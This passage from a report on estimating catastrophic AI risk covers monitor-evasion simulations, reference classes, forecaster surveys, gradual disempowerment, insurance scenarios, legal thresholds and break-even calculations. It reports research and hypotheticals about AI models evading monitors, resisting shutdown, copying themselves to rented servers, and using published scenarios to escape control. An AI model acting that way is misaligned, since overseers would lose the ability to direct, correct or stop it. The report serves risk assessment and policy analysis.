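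The score can't serve as a probability, and Huang and colleagues don't claim that it can. They describe it as closeness to the conditions under which control could be lost. The score doesn't even equal the failure rate in the simulation, since Qwen3.5-27B failed in 32% of cases and no model scored above 0.17. The correlation of 0.84 between scores and failure rates doesn't make the score a probability, because it would be exactly the same if every model had failed a tenth as often.

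A safety team can use the score to decide which model needs attention and where. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B further on the motives where it scored worst, and told the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect. The failure rate fell from 32% to 22%. They also found Gemini 3 Pro more prone to failure than GPT-5.2, although the two had similar capabilities. A test of capability alone would not have shown this difference. All 13 models are older than the ones behind the break-ins of summer 2026, so the ranking is already out of date.

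### Reference classes

Other researchers base their estimates on how often similar things have ended badly, without modeling how AI would cause the harm. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected dozens of comparisons for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people at nearly everything. His estimates of the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which comparisons he used and how he combined them.

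The choice of comparison accounts for most of that range. One class consists of species affected by the arrival of a much more intelligent one, as large animals were by humans, and has a weighted average extinction rate of 6.7%. Another consists of threats that people have said could wipe out humanity, such as asteroids and engineered diseases, and its average is 0.005%, more than a thousand times lower. Freitas-Groff notes that the animals faced an intelligent competitor, which fits the worry about AI, but that biological extinction may work differently. The second class offers actual data on threats such as asteroids, but asteroids don't have goals, as an AI might.

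A third class asks how often a frightening invention has led to extinction. The answer is never, so Freitas-Groff needed a rule for turning zero into a probability. He used a statistical starting assumption that is equivalent to having already seen half an extinction and half a survival:

Estimate = 0.5 ÷ (number of frightening inventions + 1)
7 inventions: 0.5 ÷ 8 = 6.3%
80 inventions: 0.5 ÷ 81 = 0.6%

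Freitas-Groff's published range for this class is almost the same, 0.61% to 6.33%. The answer changes tenfold depending on whether gunpowder, railways or nuclear power counted as frightening, which is a question for historians. An equally defensible starting assumption, one extinction and one survival, would nearly double the estimates. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that the extinction figures depend heavily on this choice.

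His estimates for the share of humanity's resources that AGI would come to control are much higher, from 5% to 60%. That share includes much that people might welcome, such as AI systems running factories for their owners. He treats his figures as a starting point for further adjustment and warns against taking them as final.

### Superforecasters and AI experts

Forecasting tournaments collect many people's judgements instead of relying on a chosen comparison. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12% and 2.1% respectively. Months of discussion, with prizes for persuasive arguments, did not close the gap.

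The institute tried again, asking a smaller group to spend weeks working through their disagreement. It paired people who were worried about AI with sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The worried side's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Both sides had read the same material by the end, but they seem to have had different general expectations of how fast the world changes and how well people adapt. No event due in the next few years would have settled that difference.

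Some of the tournament's short-term questions have since been resolved, and AI did better than both groups expected. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July. The experts came closer, but the institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their views on extinction, so this does little to show that the experts' 3% deserves more trust. The mathematics result is evidence about the speed of progress, which corresponds to Carlsmith's first premise, and the two groups may disagree mostly about the later ones.

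### Whether a rough number is better than none

The estimates look like rival answers to one question, but they describe different events:

| Source | Event | By | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | 5%, later more than 10% |
| June 2026 bowtie preprint | Humans lose control of advanced AI, including through misuse | 2070 | 12.8% |
| Freitas-Groff | Human extinction caused by AGI | 2070 | 0.01% to 17% |
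| AI experts, 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |

People could lose control of AI permanently without dying out, or lose it for a month and get it back. Critics of overall probability estimates say the lack of an agreed end state is a basic defect, because two people can't disagree about a probability unless they have the same event in mind. They also point out that there is no record of societies with advanced AI to use as a baseline, and that safeguards may all fail for the same reason. These objections are stronger than the general complaint that probabilities of unique events are subjective, because each concerns something a better model would have to include.

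Defenders of such estimates reply that decisions about AI can't wait for better evidence. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned against the 1986 launch without data from large statistical trials. Doing nothing also carries risk, so decision-makers have to use imprecise, contested probabilities from experts. The comparison makes the AI case look somewhat stronger than it is, because the engineers had seen damaged seals on earlier flights. But the point about decisions holds, since a government that sets a safety budget while refusing to estimate the probability of loss of control still acts as if it had an estimate.

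A rough figure can be enough for that budget. Spread over the 78 years to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 20,000 a year, the same as the 1975 study's figure for a core melt at one reactor. If a research programme could remove a tenth of the risk, then with 8 billion people alive it would be expected to save about 3 million lives on the superforecasters' figure and 24 million on the experts'. Either way, the programme is worth a great deal of money. Even the sceptical figures are too high for the subject to be easily dismissed as a tiny chance of enormous harm. The assumed tenth is still weak, because nobody knows how much risk a given programme removes.

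Overall estimates are useful for deciding whether to take loss of control seriously, but a regulator who must approve or block a model's release needs to know the marginal risk, meaning how much the release would raise the probability of catastrophe. None of the five rows in the table gives it. Suppose a release would raise the probability of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people from 5.0% to 5.1%. That is 8 million more expected deaths, yet no method described here could tell 5.0% from 5.1%, or even from 4%.

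Kent's advice from the collider dispute applies to both questions. He wanted societies to agree in advance on an acceptable level of catastrophic risk, and researchers to check well before any risky experiment whether it would stay within that level. He also wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to join the debate. Based on a comparison with policy on radiation hazards, he put the acceptable chance of human extinction at no more than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Even the superforecasters' figure is almost 50 billion times higher. Many people would accept more risk for AI than for a physics experiment because they expect greater benefits from it. How much more is a political question, which societies could answer without first settling the probability.

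### Ratings in words

SaferAI, the research organisation behind Murray and colleagues' method and its companion report on cyberattacks, had written that it planned to extend the approach to loss of control. But in a later online discussion of that work, one of its authors said that for loss of control the group was pursuing "a very different approach that is more qualitative in nature". In the same exchange, a critic argued that experts would do better estimating the final damage directly than estimating each small step. The author answered that narrow questions keep experts on the same scenario, so that any remaining disagreement is about the numerical values. This works for ransomware, because most experts can agree on what an attack looks like, but most of the disagreement about loss of control is over the scenario itself.

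Anthropic also states its estimate in words. In a 2025 pilot report, it judged the risk that Claude Opus 4 would take misaligned actions leading to a catastrophe to be very low but not negligible. The report supports this with arguments about what the model could do, whether it seems to have dangerous goals, and whether people would notice such actions. Outsiders can challenge each argument, which is harder to do with a single percentage whose origin is unclear.

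But "very low" could mean one in a thousand to one reader and one in ten million to another. A company unwilling to give a range could at least state what event and period the rating covers, and whether the rating has changed since the previous model. Even then, if the rating moved from "very low" to "low", a regulator would know that the risk had risen but not whether it had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

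## Gradual and structural risks: harm without a single triggering event

A regulator who reads that the risk of losing control of AI is "very low" at least knows what kind of event to watch for. But if companies and governments gradually hand over more work and decisions to AI because it is useful, people could end up poorer or with less say over their lives without any such event.

### Why the usual formula does not fit

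Murray and colleagues, who developed SaferAI's method, calculate risk as the product of three terms:

Risk = how often a harmful sequence starts × the chance that it runs to the end × the harm it does

This works for ransomware, where each attack has a beginning, an attacker and a victim. If entry-level jobs are disappearing, the starting event is unclear. It might be the launch of a chatbot, or a company's decision to hire two trainees instead of three. Counting every such decision would give millions of events a year, almost all of them harmless on their own. There are no attackers to count either, because the managers are acting legally and often sensibly.

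Estimating the harm term requires agreement on what counts as harm. A bank that replaces call-centre staff with AI may cut its fees, so customers gain while the staff lose their jobs. An economist adding up the money might find a net benefit where a trade union finds serious harm. Harms to rights and fairness, which Ziosi and colleagues gave as examples of harms that are hard to estimate clearly, are even harder to add up. An auditor can count how many more women than men a hiring system rejects, but the count doesn't measure how serious the unfairness is.

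Causes can also feed back on one another. Fewer trainees today means fewer skilled workers in ten years, which gives companies another reason to buy AI. SaferAI's models can't represent such a loop, because they cover a single year and link causes to effects in one direction only. Other techniques can follow a system over time, but Murray and colleagues note that these need values people rarely observe. They do not claim that their method applies to "more diffuse risks that rely on cascading effects over time", and they give labour market disruption as an example.

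### How gradual disempowerment would happen

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could permanently lose influence over society without any AI system seizing power. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Pay for work has made up about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. The argument then goes through five steps:

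1. Companies adopt AI because it is cheaper and easier to scale than staff, and those that refuse lose business to their rivals.
2. Less income goes to workers, so people have less to spend and companies have less reason to make what they want.
3. Governments raise more of their tax from AI profits and less from wages. They then have less reason to educate citizens or listen to them, like some states that live on oil revenue.
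4. AI takes over much of the work of the police and the army, leaving fewer people who could refuse an order.
5. AI produces more of what people read and watch, and people rely on it for advice and company, which could make it harder for them to organise against the other changes.

This can happen without a plot, unlike a seizure of power by insiders. Fixing one step may also make another worse. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they now rely for their income on a government that no longer depends on them.

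Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but decide less and less. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy and other necessities, which could lead to extinction. Some people would consider relative disempowerment acceptable in exchange for prosperity, so two analysts could look at the same future society and disagree about whether the harm had happened. A forecaster therefore has no clear event to assign a probability to, at least for relative disempowerment.

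The main evidence against the argument is historical. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this one include only feedback that makes matters worse. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and resist, so a trend can stall or reverse. This is a strong reason not to treat the five steps as a forecast. But Jedlička somewhat overstates the objection, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They argue that companies with growing economic power could use it to sway governments and public opinion. Neither side has measured how strong the resistance would be.

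Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to measure some of the changes:

| Change | Possible measure | What the measure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces workers | Shares of GDP going to labour and to AI | Whether other income makes up for lost wages |
| Companies delegate decisions | Share of major decisions made mainly by AI | Whether managers could still overrule it |
| AI shapes culture | Share of popular content made mainly by people | Whether people are worse off for it |
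| Government relies on AI | Complexity of laws, and AI's role in courts and security | Whether voters can still change policy |
| People lose influence permanently | None | Where the point of no return lies |

They acknowledge that there is no outside reference point for judging how well many of these systems serve people, and they list the tipping points as an open research question. Measuring all four shares now would provide a useful baseline for later years, but not a probability that the outcome in the last row will occur.

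### What payroll data show

The best data on these changes concern jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed records from the payroll company ADP covering millions of US workers up to June 2026. They found no evidence of widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. The gap has widened steadily since they first reported it in August 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

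The 19% is a difference between two groups, so it doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. In a simplified example with 1,000 young workers in each group at the start, three different histories produce the same gap:

Exposed jobs disappear: 810 against 1,000
Exposed jobs hold steady while the others grow: 1,000 against 1,235
105 people switch from exposed jobs to the others: 895 against 1,105

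In the third case, nobody is unemployed. A government planning unemployment benefits would need to know which case it faced, and it can't determine that from the gap alone.

The cause is also in dispute. According to Fortune (2026), critics immediately challenged the original finding, even though the researchers had tried to control for other economic shocks. Brookings, a US think tank, says such studies compare employment trends with measures of each occupation's exposure to AI. Another shock to the same occupations, such as higher interest rates or the aftereffects of overhiring during the pandemic, could produce the same pattern.

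A brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the US and the UK. It also reports that older workers' employment in the same occupations stayed fairly stable or grew, which a general slump in those occupations wouldn't easily explain. However, the effects in the other studies began in 2022, and ChatGPT was launched only in November of that year, so any decline that began earlier needs another explanation. AI is a plausible cause of part of the gap, but nobody has established how much.

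The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* tracks these groups because some of them can give early warning of trends in the wider economy. This claim can be tested, because if young workers are the first to be affected, other groups in exposed occupations should follow. More than three years after ChatGPT's launch, experienced workers have not followed, though this may change as AI systems take on longer tasks.

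### From an employment gap to a social breakdown

This evidence falls far short of showing a catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a path to one in which AI becomes widely used, displaces people from paid work and leaves them unable to afford basic necessities.

The payroll data give evidence about only the second step, and only for one age group in one country. To estimate the probability of lasting breakdown, an analyst would also need to know how many displaced workers find other jobs, how much wages fall, how much of the loss governments make up, and at what point hardship causes a breakdown that institutions can't repair. Past recessions offer some evidence on the first three, but demand for workers usually recovers after a recession, and with AI it might not. As with political persuasion, the first step is measurable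 and most of the uncertainty is in the later ones.

### What 272 experts estimated

Researchers can also ask experts for the final probability directly. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can revise their own. Of the 272 specialists, 214 completed all three rounds.

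The survey covered 24 kinds of risk, including fraud, cyberattacks, power centralisation, and inequality and unemployment. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 66 people were eligible to rate inequality and unemployment. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carried on as usual, and once assuming "pragmatic mitigations".

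Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths, financial losses of at least $100 billion, or a non-financial harm such as the global collapse of democracy. The average expert gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe for 18 of the 24 risks if nothing changed. With mitigations, all 24 stayed above 5% and five stayed above 10%, including inequality and unemployment (11%) and power centralisation (11%, down from 18%).

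The financial threshold is surprisingly easy to reach for a risk to jobs:

1 million workers × $20,000 lost per year × 5 years = $100 billion

Many people would call this a serious problem, but few would consider it as bad as a million deaths. The scale's wording adds to the confusion by describing the same level of financial harm as "economic collapse". An expert who thought of the dollar figure and one who thought of a collapse could give very different probabilities even if they expected the same future. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent across kinds of harm, and that experts may find gradual social changes harder to picture on the scale than security threats.

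An average can also hide disagreement. If one expert in five says 50% and the rest say zero, the average is 10%, the same as if everyone said 10%. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts differed sharply about the probability of catastrophe.

Nor can readers combine the 18 figures into an overall risk. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be at least 85%:

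1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%

If the same underlying crisis accounted for all of these risks, the probability of at least one occurring could be as low as 21.5%, the figure for the highest-rated risk. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about this combined probability and warn against inferring it.

The larger problem is that no shared model connects the experts' answers to evidence. When a new trial measures how much AI helps novices in a laboratory, an analyst can put the result into Righetti's model of biological attacks and recalculate. But if the gap for young workers grew from 19% to 25%, the survey gives an analyst no way to work out how far the 11% for inequality and unemployment should move. The survey is also vague about mitigations, because Saeri and colleagues kept the description short to avoid steering the experts. The fall from 18% to 11% for power centralisation therefore can't be credited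 to any particular law.

The figures still have some uses. A research funder could reasonably conclude that specialists see power centralisation as a threat comparable to cyberattacks, and pay for better data on it. Repeating the survey with the same people and wording would show whether their concern is growing. Saeri and colleagues go further and argue that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. But they acknowledge in a footnote that the figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The dam safety frameworks they cite set limits for risks that engineers can partly derive from floods and past failures. Applying such a limit to the panel's average gives that average more authority than the evidence supports. Ziosi and colleagues similarly warn that numerical scores can create false precision, especially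 when people use them to compare different kinds of risk.

Individual estimates have the same weakness. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to human extinction. This is an informed opinion, but no measurement available today could show that 5% would be a better estimate.

### Indicators with trigger levels

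A government that can't defend a probability can choose an indicator and decide in advance what it will do if the indicator reaches a set level. For example, it could promise to subsidise apprenticeships if the gap for young workers reached 25%. This avoids an argument over the odds of catastrophe, and anyone can check whether the gap has reached 25%.

The trigger level is hard to justify, however, because no past cases show where the danger begins. The response may also be wrong if the indicator moved for another reason. Apprenticeships might help regardless of what caused the gap, but a tax on AI would do little about a gap caused by high interest rates.

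An indicator can look healthy until it is too late. Kulveit and colleagues describe a simple model in which AI automates more and more tasks until it does them all. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. If the model is right, a government watching average wages would see good news for most of the transition. Economic growth could be misleading in the same way, since relative disempowerment can happen in a booming economy. Watching several indicators would help, as long as they don't all depend on the same early gains.

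### Scenario models

A scenario model works out what would follow from stated assumptions, without giving the chance that those assumptions are true. It can represent feedback, but small changes in the feedback can change the result completely. In this invented example, AI systems make 5% of a country's economic decisions without human approval. Competition increases that share by 15% of its current level each year, while laws, strikes and public distrust push it back down. After 20 years:

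No resistance: 5% × 1.15²⁰ = 82%
Resistance of 10% a year: 5% × 1.05²⁰ = 13%
Resistance of 20% a year: 5% × 0.95²⁰ = 2%

The first line looks like gradual disempowerment, and the last looks like a technology that people rejected. Jedlička objects that published scenarios tend to resemble the first line, and quotes one model of AI improving itself that "operates under the assumption of no external disruptions" other than limited resources. A modeller should therefore publish results for several strengths of resistance. The spread between those results is still not a probability range, because nobody knows how likely each strength is.

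Publishing a scenario can also change what happens. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail cause the failure by withdrawing their money. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and companies to invest less in skills they think AI will soon replace. Students who read that junior programming jobs are about to vanish may train for something else, which could widen the gap for young workers even if employers wanted as many programmers as before. A warning could also prompt a government to protect those jobs, and the forecast would then look wrong because people had acted on it.

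## Estimating how bad an event would be when its likelihood is unknown

A health ministry has to decide how many ventilators to store even if it can't say how likely an engineered epidemic is. It can start from a conditional severity estimate, which describes how much harm an event would cause if it happened. People can often make this estimate when they can't estimate the event's probability, because it depends on things they can inspect, such as the number of hospital beds or how long a company can work without its computers.

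### From a scenario to a range

Take the hypothetical hospital group, for which a shutdown of every site would cost €100 million. To get a figure like that, an assessor first fixes the scenario, much as a nuclear regulator fixes the adversary in a design basis threat. Here, attackers disable the computers at all ten sites on the same day. The assessor then traces the consequences. Suppose each closed site loses €400,000 a day, and rebuilding the systems costs €20 million however long it takes. The main unknown is the length of the shutdown, so the assessor varies it:

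5 days: 10 × €0.4 million × 5 + €20 million = €40 million
20 days: 10 × €0.4 million × 20 + €20 million = €100 million
60 days: 10 × €0.4 million × 60 + €20 million = €260 million

The last step is to label the range with its condition, as in "If attackers shut all ten sites, the group would lose €40 million to €260 million." Without the "if", a reader could mistake the range for a forecast.

The assessor also has to say whose losses the estimate counts. When a patient goes to a rival hospital, the group loses money, but society loses much less. Deaths need to be reported separately, because converting them to euros would hide a judgement that readers may want to make themselves.

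Omitting a small detail from a scenario can change the loss estimate a lot. The Atlanta car bomb scenario, which Carpenter and colleagues use as their model, allows insurers to limit injured workers' claims to medical expenses. Without that instruction, one insurer might add decades of disability payments and another might not, and their totals would differ for reasons unrelated to the bomb.

### Lloyd's and the payment system

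Lloyd's (2023), the London insurance market, published a much larger scenario, produced with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies. In it, attackers hide malicious code in a routine update to software that financial firms use to confirm transactions. The update reaches tens of thousands of networks. Customers then can't pay, banks can't clear payments, and lending between banks stops. The model measures the damage as lost global GDP over five years.

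| Version | Global loss over five years | Probability Lloyd's attached |
|---|---|---|
| Major | $2.2 trillion | 3.32% |
| Severe | About $9 trillion (inferred from the other figures) | 0.50% |
| Extreme | $16 trillion | 0.12% |

The headline figure of $3.5 trillion is an average of the three versions weighted by their probabilities, although it looks like a pure severity estimate. The mildest version gets 84% of the weight. Equal weights would raise the average to about $9 trillion. For anyone who distrusts the probabilities, the range of $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion is therefore better to quote than the headline figure.

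There is a good reason to distrust them. Lloyd's describes 3.32% as the chance of the major version within five years and also as a "1 in 30-year" event. These are different claims:

3.32% over five years: about once in 150 years
Once in 30 years: 1 − (29/30)⁵ = 16% over five years

The expected loss of $140 billion has the same problem, since it could be a yearly or a five-year figure. The loss range is the same under either reading.

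The range of estimates depends on the scenario. The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* points out that the Lloyd's scenario needs several unprecedented attacks to succeed at once, on independent systems run by different organisations. The UK's National Risk Register models an attack on a single financial network, and gives even that only a "remote chance". The article also points out that the hackers in the scenario divert money through a system that has supposedly stopped clearing payments. A reviewer can catch such a contradiction without knowing any probabilities, and should look for one before arguing about the total loss.

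Lloyd's (2024) put the loss in its pandemic scenario at $7.3 trillion to $41.7 trillion. The top of that range is nearly six times the bottom, compared with seven times for the payment attack. The ranges are about equally wide even though there is a long record of pandemics and none of a global payment failure. Both ranges come from choosing three levels of severity, so their widths don't measure how much is known about either event.

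### Severity in law and company policy

Legislators already use severity to decide which AI risks are catastrophic. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident involving certain kinds of conduct, such as expert-level help with making a biological weapon. "Foreseeable and material" excludes far-fetched scenarios, but the law doesn't specify a numerical probability.

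New York's RAISE Act now uses the same figures, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives them a practical reason to label conditional estimates clearly.

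OpenAI's main safety framework reserves "severe harm" for much larger events than the state laws do. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how OpenAI complies with the law, uses a threshold close to California's.

| Document | Harm to people | Financial harm |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | Over $1 billion in property damage or loss |
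| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 killed | $1 billion in property damage or losses |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |

An attack that killed 300 people and destroyed $5 billion of property would count as a catastrophe under California and New York law but would fall short of severe harm in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI acknowledges that its two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. The framework's higher threshold may also change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, though OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied it on 1 September.

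These lines are policy choices. An earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and no study of AI could show that 50 is right and 100 is wrong. A severity estimate can still help decide whether a scenario is over the line, and it often doesn't have to be precise. The hospital group's worst case of €260 million is well under California's $1 billion threshold, and Lloyd's mildest case is 2,200 times the threshold. But Lloyd's figure is for lost GDP, while the threshold covers property damage, so a company would have to work out how much of the loss was property damage before relying on the comparison.

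The single-incident rule also excludes large losses spread across many smaller incidents. A thousand AI-assisted ransomware attacks costing $5 million each would do $5 billion of damage, but none would count as a catastrophe under either law.

### The break-even test

A severity estimate can guide spending even when nobody can defend a probability. Suppose a safeguard costs C a year and would lower the annual probability of an event from p₀ to p₁. If the event would cost L, the safeguard pays for itself when the expected loss it prevents is larger than its cost:

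(p₀ − p₁) × L > C
p₀ − p₁ > C ÷ L

For a safeguard costing $50 million a year and an event costing $10 billion, the break-even point is:

$50 million ÷ $10 billion = 0.5 percentage points a year

The decision-maker no longer has to estimate the probability itself. They have to judge whether the safeguard would lower it by more than half a percentage point, which means thinking about both the starting risk and how well the safeguard works:

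| Share of the risk the safeguard removes | Annual probability needed beforehand |
|---|---|
| All of it | More than 0.5% |
| Half | More than 1% |
| A tenth | More than 5% |

If everyone involved thinks the event would happen less than once in 200 years, the safeguard can't pay for itself on this scenario alone, however well it works. If they think it could happen once in 20 years, the safeguard has to remove a tenth of the risk to break even.

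The test is most useful when the break-even point is far from every serious estimate. In modeling biological attacks, Righetti assumes 2.5 million deaths per epidemic and values each life at about $8.3 million, for a total of roughly $21 trillion. A $50 million safeguard would then break even if it lowered the annual probability of such an epidemic by about 1 in 400,000. Righetti's baseline probability is 0.15% a year, so the safeguard would have to remove about one six-hundredth of the risk. If that baseline were a hundred times too high, the safeguard would still have to remove only a sixth, so specialists who disagree about the baseline could still agree to buy it.

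Whether a company's own safeguards are worth their cost can depend on which severity threshold it uses. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%. If a company spent $5 billion a year on the computing involved, the monitoring would cost $1 billion a year. To break even against a $200 billion event, it would have to reduce the event's annual probability by half a percentage point. To break even against a $1 billion event, it would have to prevent one every year that was otherwise certain to happen. The monitoring might still be worth having, but the company would need to add up the savings from the other events it prevents.

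The loss also depends on who bears it. A company worth $2 billion can't lose more than that, even if its model does $10 billion of damage to other people. For the company, the $50 million safeguard is worth buying only if it lowers the probability of the event by at least 2.5 percentage points, compared with 0.5 points for society. The company could therefore sensibly refuse a safeguard that the public should want. Liability insurance can narrow this gap if the insurer covers the other $8 billion and charges more to companies without the safeguard.

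The formula leaves some questions to judgement. Like any calculation of expected harm, it can give a rare disaster and a frequent small loss the same weight. It also treats the fall in probability as fixed, although an attacker may respond to a safeguard by choosing another target. And it requires a single figure for L, which for some events is as hard to estimate as the probability.

### When past losses say little about the average

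A heavy-tailed distribution is one in which a few extreme events account for most of the total loss. A standard example is the Pareto distribution. If the smallest loss is €1 million, the chance that a loss exceeds x million is:

P(loss > x) = x^(−α)

A smaller α means a heavier tail. The average loss, in millions of euros, is α ÷ (α − 1) when α is above 1, and infinite when α is 1 or less. With α = 1.1, the average loss is €11 million, but half of all losses are below €1.9 million. About one loss in 160 exceeds €100 million, and those losses make up 63% of the total.

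Suppose an insurer has records of 20 such events. There is an 88% chance that none of them exceeded €100 million. In that case, the recorded average will typically be about €4 million, little more than a third of the true average, and the insurer will see nothing in the records to suggest that it is too low.

Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb argued in 2020 that deaths in epidemics have a tail this heavy or heavier, so the average of past epidemics is a poor guide to the true mean. An epidemic can't kill more people than are alive, so the true mean must be finite, but it depends on where the ceiling is. For losses with α = 0.8 and a ceiling of €10 billion, the average is about €28 million. Raising the ceiling to €1 trillion raises the average to about €75 million, although only about one loss in 1,600 reaches even €10 billion.

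A second reply is that a few dozen events can't establish α well enough to support such strong conclusions. This is also correct, but it gives little comfort. With 20 records, the standard error of α is about 0.25 when the true value is 1.1, so the data can't reliably separate 1.1 from 1.5. Insurers deal with this by limiting what they will pay:

| α | Average loss | Average payout with a €100 million limit |
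|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | €3 million | €2.8 million |
| 1.1 | €11 million | €4.7 million |
| 1.05 | €21 million | €5.1 million |

The average loss varies sevenfold across these values of α, but the insurer's average payout less than doubles because the policy limit leaves the extreme losses with the customer or the state. A government can't cap its losses this way, so it is better off publishing a typical loss, a very bad loss and the assumed ceiling than a single average.

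People disagree about the maximum harm that loss of control could cause. OpenAI's governance framework defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, including conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. That definition could cover anything from a theft to human extinction. The maximum would be about 8 billion deaths if only people now alive are counted, and much higher if future generations are included. An assessor can still estimate the harm from a narrower scenario, such as an agent that copies itself to rented servers and runs for 30 days before anyone stops it, but that figure shouldn't be treated as an estimate for loss of control as a whole.

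### Pairing storytellers with underwriters

Carpenter and colleagues want to turn scenarios into a routine. They sort possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has. Their procedure moves events from the last group into the middle one:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of one catastrophe.
2. Insurance underwriters estimate its probability and the loss if it happened.
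3. The underwriters also update their estimates for any real events in the meantime.
4. The agency combines everything into one estimate of risk.
5. It publishes the story and the estimate, then starts again with a new story.

The combined estimate adds frequency times average loss for the observed events and for the imagined ones. Suppose no AI catastrophe has happened, and underwriters have priced two imagined ones:

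0.5% a year × $10 billion = $50 million a year
0.01% a year × $500 billion = $50 million a year

An analyst who uses only history would put the risk at zero. One who informally accounts for 30% of the imagined risk would estimate $30 million and miss the other $70 million. In the paper's model, informal analysts leave events out, so they underestimate how often catastrophes happen but not necessarily how bad each one is.

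In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses an AI system to help make a nerve agent and spreads it on the New York subway, where 5,000 people ride in the contaminated cars. Under the paper's method, scenarios meant for prevention must include at least one point where a different action would have stopped the loss. Here, for example, a request to the AI system could trigger a check of laboratories. An agency can use this part of the exercise even if it believes none of the probabilities.

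The probabilities are the weak part of this method. Underwriters have no past claims to learn from, and Carpenter and colleagues concede that the estimates can't be checked against reality unless a catastrophe happens. Their model assumes that underwriters' errors in estimating losses average out to zero. If underwriters as a group estimate losses ten times too low, writing more scenarios won't correct the error. The model also assumes that the average loss from a catastrophe is finite, which excludes the most heavy-tailed loss distributions.

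The scenarios can also be biased towards dramatic events or ones that resemble past disasters. Publishing them might help criminals, and an AI system trying to escape control could use them to avoid whatever people had prepared for. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios private, which would make them harder for outsiders to criticise.

### Whether the most frightening story wins

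When severity is estimated without likelihood, an author who wants money for a favoured safeguard has an incentive to exaggerate. The author can add another city, another failed backup or another billion victims to the scenario, and each addition lowers the reduction in probability that the safeguard needs to break even. In the most extreme scenarios, the test stops distinguishing between proposals. At $8.3 million per death, 8 billion deaths would come to about $66 quadrillion, and a $50 million safeguard would break even by lowering the annual probability by less than one in a billion. Almost any proposal that mentions extinction would pass, including useless ones, because nobody can show that a safeguard's effect is smaller than that. Jackson and colleagues make a related complaint about the literature on catastrophic AI risk, where scenarios without probabilities are hard to use for setting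 priorities or comparing policies.

Carpenter and colleagues reply that in their procedure underwriters price scenarios written by other people, so they can give a terrifying scenario a frequency close to zero. This works only if the underwriters become more sceptical as the scenarios become more extreme. The paper also models the opposite case, in which anxious underwriters overestimate a disaster so much that a regulator blocks a technology it should have allowed. It warns against rules that demand the most restrictive response whenever someone can imagine the end of the world, and says that a worst-case scenario should include how people would fight back.

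That reply brings probability back in, so it can't help a decision-maker who has decided that no probability is defensible. A more modest answer is to avoid ranking different events by severity alone, and to use severity for comparing responses to the same event. Suppose a backup payment network costs $50 million a year and would cut the loss from a failure by $4 billion, while training bank staff to process payments by hand costs $40 million and would cut it by $1 billion. Neither makes the failure less likely:

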